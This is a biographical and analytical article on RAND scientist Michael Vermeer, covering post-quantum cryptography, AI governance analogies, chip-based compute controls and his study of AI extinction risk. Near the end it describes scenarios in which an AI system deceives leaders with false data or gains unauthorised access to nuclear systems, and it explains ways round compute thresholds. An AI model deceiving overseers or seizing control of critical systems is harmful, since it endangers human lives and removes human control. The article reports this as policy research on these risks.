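# Michael J. D. Vermeer's career and his work on AI risk at RAND

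## Training, career at RAND and earlier technology work

Michael J. D. Vermeer is a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit that does policy research for governments and other clients. He writes about how to govern new technologies and how they affect national security. Since 2024 much of his public work has been on artificial intelligence (AI), including a report comparing AI governance with that of earlier technologies, a report on whether AI could cause human extinction, and a paper on emergency measures against an AI system outside human control. Before that he worked on technology for police and courts, and on the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption.

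Vermeer has a Ph.D. in inorganic chemistry, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The biographical notes with his articles and papers don't give the university, the year, the thesis subject or the date he joined RAND, but he was publishing there by 2018. RAND's press release *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) lists him as a physical scientist in April 2020. By May 2025 he was a senior physical scientist, the title given with his *Scientific American* opinion article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025). The title does not imply laboratory work, since Christopher Pernin, who runs RAND's Army research division, is also a senior physical scientist.

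Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, lists Vermeer's fields as criminal justice, homeland security and national defence. It also says he previously served on the advisory board of a "Cybersecurity Moonshot" workshop on a trusted ecosystem.

### How RAND publishes, and who pays

Most of Vermeer's quantum work came out of the homeland security division, one of RAND's seven research divisions in the United States. That division runs the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the US Department of Homeland Security. The center is a federally funded research and development center, which means an outside organisation runs it for the government under contract. Vermeer's rogue AI paper came from another division, Global and Emerging Risks, in a unit that studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most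 intellectual tasks.

RAND peer-reviews every research report. It approves working papers for circulation without formal editing or peer review, and uses them to invite informal comments. "Expert Insights" papers are shorter and carry the label "perspective on a timely policy issue". Vermeer's rogue AI paper is in this series, runs to about twenty pages, and lists Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Henry Hargrove of RAND as peer reviewers. It is less ambitious than his research reports, as he calls the analysis preliminary and limits it to three options.

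The research is funded in two ways. One is a commission from a government body, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's for *Preparing for Post-Quantum Critical Infrastructure* (Vermeer, Parker and Kochhar, 2022). The agency's National Risk Management Center set the question and sponsored the work under a task order. At the center's request, the researchers left out any detailed assessment of who the attackers might be. The conclusions are RAND's and do not necessarily reflect Department of Homeland Security policy.

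RAND can also start a project itself. It paid for Vermeer's first quantum report, in 2020, with gifts from supporters and income from its operations. The rogue AI paper of November 2025 had the same kind of funding, and there Vermeer names the philanthropic sources: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy. According to the same page, donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. That assurance does not extend to which subjects attract gifts, and a donor's interests can matter there just as a government sponsor's do.

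### The Priority Criminal Justice Needs Initiative

Vermeer co-led a long-running project to identify what police forces, courts and prisons need from technology and research. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, funds it through a cooperative agreement with RAND. RAND's partners are the Police Executive Research Forum, the research institute RTI International and the University of Denver. One National Institute of Justice award to this consortium, in fiscal year 2018, was for $1,497,434.

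RAND and its partners start by bringing together a panel of practitioners, researchers, manufacturers and advocacy groups, who brainstorm a list of problems and possible remedies. The panel then ranks the list using a version of the Delphi method, a mid-twentieth-century technique for getting a group judgement from experts. In a typical Delphi exercise, each member rates every item alone, sees the group's overall rating, and then rates the item again. Rating privately makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others.

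One of these panels met in May 2017, when RAND and the Police Executive Research Forum held a workshop on evidence in remote data centres. A detective in one US state may need messages that a company stores abroad, under foreign law. In *Identifying Law Enforcement Needs for Access to Digital Evidence*, Vermeer, Woods and Jackson (2018) reported wide agreement among the experts that the mutual legal assistance process, by which one government asks another to obtain evidence, could not keep up with demand. The panel suggested an online docket for requests, a study of where requests get stuck, and a uniform system of jurisdiction. It also wanted investigators to learn how to write requests of a reasonable scope, and it acknowledged that police and service providers often treat each other as adversaries.

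The official abstract gives neither the number of panellists nor a ranking. An earlier report from the same programme, *Digital Evidence and the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Goodison, Davis and Jackson, 2015), on which Vermeer was not an author, shows how the ranking worked. Its panel identified 34 needs. RAND combined two scores for each need, the benefit of meeting it and the chance that an attempt would succeed, and the Delphi rating put nine needs in the top group. The report recommended, for example, that small police departments share regional facilities for analysing digital evidence, because few can afford their own, and that examiners be retrained frequently, because devices change so quickly.

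Such a ranking reflects the views of one group of informed people at one time, and another panel could order the same list differently. To allow for this, the National Institute of Justice has planned online tools that let users re-rank the needs by their own goals. Vermeer was also second of nine authors on a broader report from RAND's criminal justice work, *Fostering Innovation Across the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Jackson, Vermeer et al., 2020). One of its proposals was a fund to cover the start-up costs of new evidence-based programmes.

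### Why a quantum computer would break common encryption

Vermeer's other large subject before AI was public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the matching private key can decrypt it. It protects much of the sensitive traffic on the internet and lets computers check each other's identity. In the RSA system, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. In a 2,048-bit key, that number has 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a useful time.

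In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer by turning the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor N = 15, for example, one picks a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a period of 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49, whose neighbours are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two prime factors of 15. The method fails for some starting numbers, in which case one picks another. With a 617-digit N, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can process a combination of very many exponents together and use interference between them to bring out the period.

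Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other public-key system in wide use. Encryption with a single shared key is much less vulnerable.

Noise from the environment corrupts the qubits in today's quantum computers within milliseconds, while Shor's method needs a far longer run. Error correction addresses this by spreading one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, usually well over a thousand for a calculation of this size. In *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, Parker and Vermeer (2023) give 4,097 qubits, before error correction, as the smallest number known to suffice for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key. The largest quantum computer in March 2023 had 433.

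### Stolen data and slow replacement

Mathematicians have already developed post-quantum cryptography, encryption that runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems from current encryption and is designed to withstand attack by a future quantum computer. *Securing Communications in the Quantum Computing Age* (2020), which Vermeer wrote with the RAND economist Evan Peet, examined whether it could be adopted in time. They reported that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive in 12 to 15 years, that standards for the new encryption would take up to five, and that a national or global changeover would take decades. "The United States has the means and very likely enough time", Vermeer said in RAND's press release, provided that it began at once. They recommended that the federal government centrally coordinate the changeover.

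An adversary can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Vermeer calls this "catch and exploit". The risk depends on how long a secret must stay secret, which he and his co-authors, following work by the mathematician Michele Mosca, call its confidentiality lifetime. Under Mosca's rule, some secrets will come out too early if the confidentiality lifetime plus the time it takes to replace the encryption is longer than the time until the computer arrives. For example, suppose that records must stay private for 10 years, that replacement takes 15, and that the computer also arrives in 15. Whatever an adversary recorded from year 5 onward will still be sensitive when it becomes readable. New encryption protects later traffic, but not what has already been recorded.

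Login systems and digital signatures face no quantum risk until a quantum computer able to break them exists. An organisation that switches to quantum-resistant cryptography before then avoids the risk completely. One that switches too late could let an attacker into its systems, which would do more harm than a leak of old messages.

In the 2022 report, Vermeer and colleagues use three earlier changes of cryptographic standard to explain why replacement should take so long. The Advanced Encryption Standard, the SHA-2 family of hash functions, and the protocol that secures web connections each took more than 15 years to reach nearly complete adoption. The researchers expect this change to be harder because it affects many communication protocols at once and because the new keys are larger, which causes trouble for equipment designed for small ones. An old standard also remains a weak point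 until nearly everybody has moved to the new one and systems can refuse to accept the old one.

Vermeer did not see quantum key distribution as a way around the problem. The technique sends encryption keys as quantum states, so that eavesdropping leaves traces, and it needs special hardware on the line. He told HPCwire, in *RAND Study Advocates Postquantum Cryptography* (2020), that it might find niche uses but was very immature and had serious scaling problems.

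Vermeer's 2023 journal article *The Evolution of the Post-Quantum Cyber Environment* noted that the changeover to post-quantum cryptography depends on international standards bodies, where China has tried to influence decisions. In *Supporting the Future Effectiveness of Post-Quantum Cryptography*, RAND researcher Alvin Moon and Vermeer argued that cryptographic research benefits from open access to its results.

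### Rating 55 critical functions

In the 2022 report, Vermeer and colleagues tried to identify who should worry first about quantum computers breaking cryptography. The US government keeps a list of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water, running elections and generating electricity, whose failure would seriously harm the country. For each function, they asked which systems use vulnerable cryptography and whether an attacker with a quantum computer could disrupt the whole function by breaking it. They gave little weight to damage to a single company if the function would survive.

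They rated each function for urgency, for the number of organisations that would have to act, for the cost to each organisation, and for other factors that could ease or worsen the change. Then they combined the ratings into a priority for government help. Six functions came out high, 15 medium and 34 low. These are the six:

| Function | Urgency | Scope | Cost per organisation | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
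| Internet content and communication services | High | High | Medium | Make it harder |
| Distributing electricity | Medium | High | High | Neutral |
| Protecting sensitive information | High | High | High | Neutral |
| Generating electricity | Medium | High | High | Neutral |
| Information technology products and services | High | High | High | Neutral |
| Materiel and operational support to defence | High | High | High | Neutral |

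The most useful finding is that nearly every other function has to wait for three of the 55 to supply the tools: internet services, information technology products, and identity management, which issues the digital certificates that computers use to recognise each other. If the firms in those three move early, a large part of the national vulnerability goes away quickly, even though thousands of other organisations still have work to do. Identity management got only a medium priority for help, so the functions most important to the changeover were not always those that most needed assistance.

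In 2020 Peet had said that the problem of stolen data "urgently needs to be addressed", but in 2022 the researchers concluded that very few functions needed to treat it as urgent. They reasoned that collecting and storing traffic for years is expensive, and that few functions handle data valuable enough to justify it. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about what attackers want, while the rest of the analysis mostly considered what attackers could do. The ratings as a whole are also expert judgements, based largely on published literature and earlier RAND work, and an inventory of the systems in use was beyond the scope of the project.

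Eighteen of the functions depend heavily on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. Most of the eighteen were rated low. Vermeer, Heitzenrater and colleagues looked at them more closely in a follow-up, *Evaluating Cryptographic Vulnerabilities Created by Quantum Computing in Industrial Control Systems* (2023). They recommended planning for "cryptographic agility" in embedded devices, so that an operator can change the algorithm without rebuilding the equipment.

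### The electricity needed to break one key

Researchers usually state the size of a code-breaking quantum computer in qubits and hours, which tell a policymaker very little. In 2023 the physicist Edward Parker and Vermeer tried to restate it in electricity and dollars. They found no earlier estimate of this kind. Their starting point is true by definition:

energy = (number of qubits × running time) × average power per qubit

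Many researchers had estimated the quantity in brackets, and their figures had fallen fast. In 2009 the estimate for breaking one 2,048-bit RSA key was 6.5 billion qubits running for 410 days. By 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå had reduced it to 20 million qubits running for about seven hours. Almost all of the improvement came from better algorithms and system design, with similar assumptions about the hardware.

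Parker and Vermeer had no existing figure for power per qubit, so they improvised one. Superconducting qubits sit in a refrigerator close to absolute zero, and the refrigerator draws about the same power however many qubits are inside. Google's Sycamore machine used about 26 kilowatts for 53 qubits, while a more specialised D-Wave machine used 25 kilowatts for more than 5,000. IBM was planning a refrigerator for 4,158 qubits. Dividing 26 kilowatts by 4,158 gives 6.25 watts per qubit, roughly what an LED bulb uses.

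Twenty million qubits at 6.25 watts each need 125 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a typical coal-fired power plant. Over 7.1 hours, that comes to about 890 megawatt-hours, or $64,000 for one key at the US industrial electricity price of the time. The estimate leaves out construction, staff and liquid helium. It also omits the extra computing for error correction, which would raise the figure, and economies of scale, which would lower it. The authors call the estimate "extremely rough" and acknowledge that a reader may reasonably doubt whether it is useful at all.

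They were more confident that, for a long time, only states and similarly rich organisations would have such a machine. That conclusion depends more on the 125-megawatt power supply and the construction cost, which they called enormous but did not estimate. The $64,000 alone does not support it, because many criminal groups could pay that much if somebody else owned the machine.

### The threat in 2026

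Both inputs have since changed or been questioned. In 2025 Gidney estimated that breaking the same RSA key would take fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time is about the same as before, so Parker and Vermeer's formula gives nearly the same electricity use per key. But the power required falls from 125 megawatts to about 6, which many companies could obtain.

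The figure for power per qubit is still in use. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (March 2026) adopts a range of 3 to 12 watts based on Parker and Vermeer's method. It also cites an optimistic bound from other researchers that is three to four orders of magnitude lower. At that bound, even the old 20-million-qubit design would need only 12 to 125 kilowatts, and the argument that only states could afford to run it would no longer hold. Nobody can settle the question until much larger machines exist, and the paper still treats a code-breaking quantum computer as a future development.

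The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its post-quantum standards in August 2024, within the period that Vermeer and Peet had expected. In an article quoted in RAND's *'No time to waste'* (2024), Parker called this "the starting gun" for a possibly unprecedented overhaul of government communications. Adoption has been slow, roughly as Vermeer predicted in 2020. ICIT, a US think tank on critical infrastructure, reports that agencies are unlikely to get new money and will have to pay for the change from existing budgets, and that many people still regard the threat as abstract and far off. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, repeats the warning about data that adversaries copy now to read later. It is too early to test Vermeer's date for the quantum computer, between 2032 and 2035.

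### From quantum computing to AI

In his quantum work, Vermeer estimates how long a change will take from how long similar changes took in the past. When he cannot answer a question directly, he divides it into parts, states his assumptions for each, and still gives an answer, noting its weaknesses.

There are few documented links between this work and his AI research. The 2022 report's statement of scope mentions AI once, as a possible use of quantum computers that the study does not cover. Vermeer cites none of his quantum or criminal justice reports in the rogue AI paper. The clearest link is Alvin Moon, who worked with him on post-quantum cryptography and on industrial control systems, and who also co-authored the extinction report.

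## Historical comparison and compute governance

Vermeer's comparison of AI with earlier technologies began as a talk. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thanks his RAND colleague Timothy Bonds for guidance on the original presentation, and Emma Westerman and Jeff Alstott of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center for the chance to speak and write on the topic. RAND published the report in August 2024, funded it with gifts from supporters, and made it the first in a series called "What Is AI Like?"

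Influential people were already proposing ways to govern AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Mozilla had published a statement calling for openness in the spirit of the early Internet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked AI developers to pause, as geneticists once did. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because of such proposals, and partly because the cases differ from one another. This makes the report useful in the current debate, but the cases are not a representative sample of how societies govern technology. Aviation is missing, for example, and automated vehicles get one footnote. He also limits the report to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

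### Four earlier technologies

In 1946 the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and forbade sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Nobody has used them in war since 1945.

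Vermeer counts this as a success for the controls that states built up over decades, including the IAEA (1957), the non-proliferation treaty (1968) and limits on trade in fissile material. These controls concentrated on things inspectors can count or detect. Secrecy about know-how helped, but nobody could take back a secret once it got out. The success was partial, since Atoms for Peace, the US programme that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons too.

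The US government paid for the early research on the Internet and then mostly left the engineers alone. They settled technical rules by circulating open "requests for comment", and in 1995 the government privatised the main network. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for governance led by the private sector. However, the government lost some power to protect its own interests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standards, once refused a US request to change them so that the authorities could lawfully read communications. Vermeer also sees the Internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge: nobody knows a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they do, it is hard to change.

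Vermeer, who knew encryption from his quantum work, uses it as a cautionary example. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government had a use for it. When academics invented public-key cryptography, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. The NSA then told an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited national security review of research.

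That agreement worked for a while. But banks and online shops began to need strong encryption, while the government still treated it as a munition and restricted its export. By 1996 a National Academies report had concluded that the advantages of wide use outweighed the disadvantages, and most of the export restrictions disappeared within a few years. Determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that US software firms lost sales. The weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

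Vermeer draws one example of success and one of failure from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Worried that modified microbes might cause cancer, they voluntarily stopped some experiments, and laboratories universally respected the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then reflected.

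The gene-editing tool CRISPR later made it possible to alter human embryos in ways that pass to their descendants, and scientists again asked for restraint. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. Some scientists called for a global moratorium, but other leading scientists thought it would not help. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Vermeer explains that the Asilomar group was small and discussed technical safety, while the embryo debate involved ethics, more money and many more people. He expects a pause on AI to fail for the same reason unless people first agree on the risks. Developers, including many who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposing a pause, promptly ignored it.

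### Which model fits which AI

Vermeer compares the technologies on four characteristics, and he does not consider the list complete. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual use? | Hard for new developers to enter? | Physical assets to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
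| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of Asilomar) | No | Yes |

His case histories depend on agreement on norms more than on anything else, but it is not among the four. He gives three scenarios for AI instead of rating it, because he thinks the answers differ between kinds of AI and may change.

Parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor. An "IAEA for AI" could then be worth having, provided other countries could enjoy the benefits without building their own research infrastructure. For AI that poses minimal risks, governments could follow the Internet model by funding neglected work, protecting privacy and leaving the rest to private standards bodies.

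In the hard case, where AI is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer warns against repeating the encryption controls. He prefers something closer to Asilomar, in which trusted bodies such as the National Academies help researchers agree on norms and write them down. This is the least convincing of his historical comparisons. Genetic engineering involves cell cultures and patients, which the law already regulates strictly, while dangerous AI in this scenario may have no physical asset worth controlling. One person can also break a norm, as a scientist did with the norm on embryos, and with a sufficiently dangerous AI system that might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

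### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The nuclear comparison attracts the most criticism of the four. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private firms lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Vermeer makes several of these points himself.

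Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because a failed policy is a warning. Her review includes work by Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND colleagues Vermeer thanks, on the Baruch Plan, an early US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Boudreaux and his co-authors concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. One could expect China to react the same way to a plan that locks in a US lead in chips, whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

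The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich objects instead that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to simplify the nuclear side. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she rejects as too simple the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Setting up the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. Vermeer suggests in his report that Hiroshima and later accidents created a public fear that AI might never match. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an equivalent shock matters less than he implies, but agreement among states is also a weaker guarantee of effective controls.

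Vermeer acknowledges the limits of historical comparison. "AI is like all these examples, and none of them", he writes, and he quotes the governance scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". He also does not predict which of his scenarios will come true, so policymakers still have to find out how dangerous AI is. They also have to find out how much it costs to build and whether anyone can control the inputs, which are both largely questions about chips.

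### From physical assets to chips

Compute refers to the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting access to them. Vermeer's report never argues for compute governance outright, but readers can infer an argument for it from the report's points. Controls on physical things tend to work better than controls on knowledge or code, and chips are physical things that governments can monitor. So if dangerous AI needs a great many chips, governments can treat such AI somewhat like nuclear material.

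His cases support the first premise only weakly. Nuclear technology and encryption fit it well. But genetic engineering involved physical materials both in the 1970s, when restraint held, and in 2018, when it broke down. Encryption controls also had some success while the agreement behind them lasted. Consensus explains the outcomes at least as well as physicality does. A better, non-historical reason to accept the premise is that a thief can make many copies of a stolen file but not of a stolen chip.

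Ansari (2026) gives reasons to think governments can monitor chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs draw enough power to be detectable, and the most advanced chips come almost entirely from TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel. However, chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. The concentration of manufacturing may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own industry. Ansari estimates that governments will lose the leverage this concentration gives them around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

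The premise that dangerous AI needs many chips is the most doubtful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, less than the open model BLOOM used in 2022. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest training runs keep growing, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26. But a higher threshold would exclude more of the models trained with less compute. Ansari also cites an argument that the current threshold is already obsolete because open models with strong reasoning have been trained with a fraction of their predecessors' compute.

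Developers can also get around a threshold without any general progress. A company can train a large "teacher" model, keep it unreleased, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold, a method called distillation. Or it can split up the training. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training.

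Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost of training no longer keeps others from using the model. No government can recall the files, and fine-tuning them for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Encryption posed the same problem, and Vermeer foresaw its return when he compared open-source AI with open-source cryptography. Running many copies at once still takes a lot of hardware, so controlling chips would limit the scale of misuse but not prevent it.

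The argument for compute governance is therefore strongest for whoever first reaches a new level of capability, and it weakens as others follow at lower cost. In Vermeer's terms, the capability moves from the nuclear scenario towards the one he compares with genetic engineering. Controls on chips provide a delay of unknown length.

### Locks built into the chips

Vermeer had already worked on such controls. In January 2024 RAND released *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper with Gabriel Kulp as lead author. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which reproduces RAND's web page for the paper, lists Vermeer as sixth of seven authors but does not specify each author's contribution. His historical report, published seven months later, does not cite the paper.

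The paper addresses a weakness in US export controls, which have restricted sales to China of chips above a certain performance level since October 2022. As Ansari points out, the rules depend on the government being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when a dealer diverts it through a third country, and stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. Kulp, Vermeer and their co-authors looked for technical features that could exempt a chip from the restrictions. A manufacturer could then sell a powerful chip abroad because the chip itself would prevent the use that worried the government. This would ease the conflict between security and sales that had wrecked encryption policy.

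Ansari describes two of the paper's designs. Under "Offline Licensing", a chip needs a licence that expires, and without a new one it drops to 1% of its normal computing performance, so a smuggled chip would soon be nearly useless. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The "Fixed Set" design limits fast connections to a group of chips authorised in advance. The buyer could use that group at full speed but could not connect several groups into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

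Both designs have to work even when whoever holds the chip is trying to defeat them. Nvidia's H100 is a popular GPU, the type of processor that most AI developers use. It already has secret keys fixed in the hardware and checks that its basic software is genuine. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and the RAND paper warned that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS (2024), a US think tank, proposed a more modest first step of making chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit. That seems the sensible standard, since a state laboratory could probably break into one chip but would struggle to break into thousands.

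The Fixed Set has become less useful because newer training methods that work over slow connections get around the limit it imposes. Licensing has held up better, but it will take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Today's chips lack the licensing mechanisms, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware (built-in software). Evaders could keep using old chips until they fail, or mix them with registered ones to push a training run over a legal limit unnoticed.

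Another problem is that a government that issues the licences can withhold them to switch off computers in another country, which few importing states will welcome. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, rather than technical feasibility, as the main obstacle to hardware governance. That understates the technical problem, since Ansari found no working prototype of several of the mechanisms a treaty would need most, although better engineering would not remove the political objection.

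### Chip controls before Congress

By December 2026 a weaker form of the idea had reached Congress in the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to show where their advanced AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they could do this through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves.

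The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it can compute. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area down. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

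In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the opposite. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone. His account fits the technical literature, which rates software-based location checks as much closer to use than licensing.

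The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and unannounced audits would address it.

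The bill is one of three on chip exports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had given it. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

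*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, recommending that new chips stop working unless they can prove their location and that direct sales to small buyers be limited. Those buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, and the three options that Newsroom America describes would help find a smuggled chip without slowing it down.

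## Scenario analysis of human extinction

Vermeer's historical comparison left it to policymakers to determine how dangerous AI is. In his next big project, he examined whether AI could kill every human being. He writes in *Scientific American* that he proposed the research himself. Pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than "AI doom", and in a differently worded version of the article he calls himself "skeptical about AI's human extinction potential".

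Many AI researchers were not sceptical. Hundreds had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer's article dates the statement to 2024, but it came out in May 2023, the date given in the online FAQ *Experts are highly concerned*.

RAND published the result, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Vermeer wrote it with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, and he describes the team as a scientist (himself), an engineer and a mathematician. He describes the work as an analysis in which the three worked out in detail how AI might cause human extinction, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length, calls it a war game.

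### A hypothesis to disprove

Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such numbers help to make policy or reduce the risk. The estimates have not converged since. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects figures as low as 10 to 20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI) and as high as 99.99 percent (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton says that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

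Even with a good forecast, a government would not know what to guard. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* had criticized the public warnings for lacking a specific pathway to extinction, which left people alarmed but unable to act. This criticism still applied in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of AI, admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

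The RAND team used scenario analysis, which means working out how an outcome could come about without assigning it a probability. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They expected the hypothesis to hold because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. One sound scenario would refute it, but failing to find one would prove much less, because three people looking at a few scenarios could have missed one. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis harder to refute and left room for the ambiguous results that followed.

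They defined extinction as the death of everyone, so a global catastrophe or social collapse with survivors did not count. They also set aside whether an AI system would ever have the goal of killing people, and asked only whether it could succeed if it tried. This avoids a long and unresolved argument about what goals future AI systems will have, but their findings can't show how likely extinction is, since that depends on both an AI system's goals and its capabilities.

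Some RAND experts would have drawn the boundary elsewhere. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a RAND panel on the subject. Two RAND experts, Welburn and Kalra, did not think AI currently posed an irreversible threat. Kalra cited humanity's resilience, much as Vermeer does. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought AI did threaten humanity's future, and they counted catastrophic effects on society as well as deaths.

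### Nuclear weapons

The team examined three threats commonly regarded as existential, starting with nuclear war. According to The Sociable, the report describes how AI could contribute to such a war. A government could deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. An AI system could deceive decision-makers with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical data. It could also gain unauthorised access to the systems involved if safeguards were weak in the future. ABC News reported that the researchers concluded AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of the safeguards on command and control, but that this could change.

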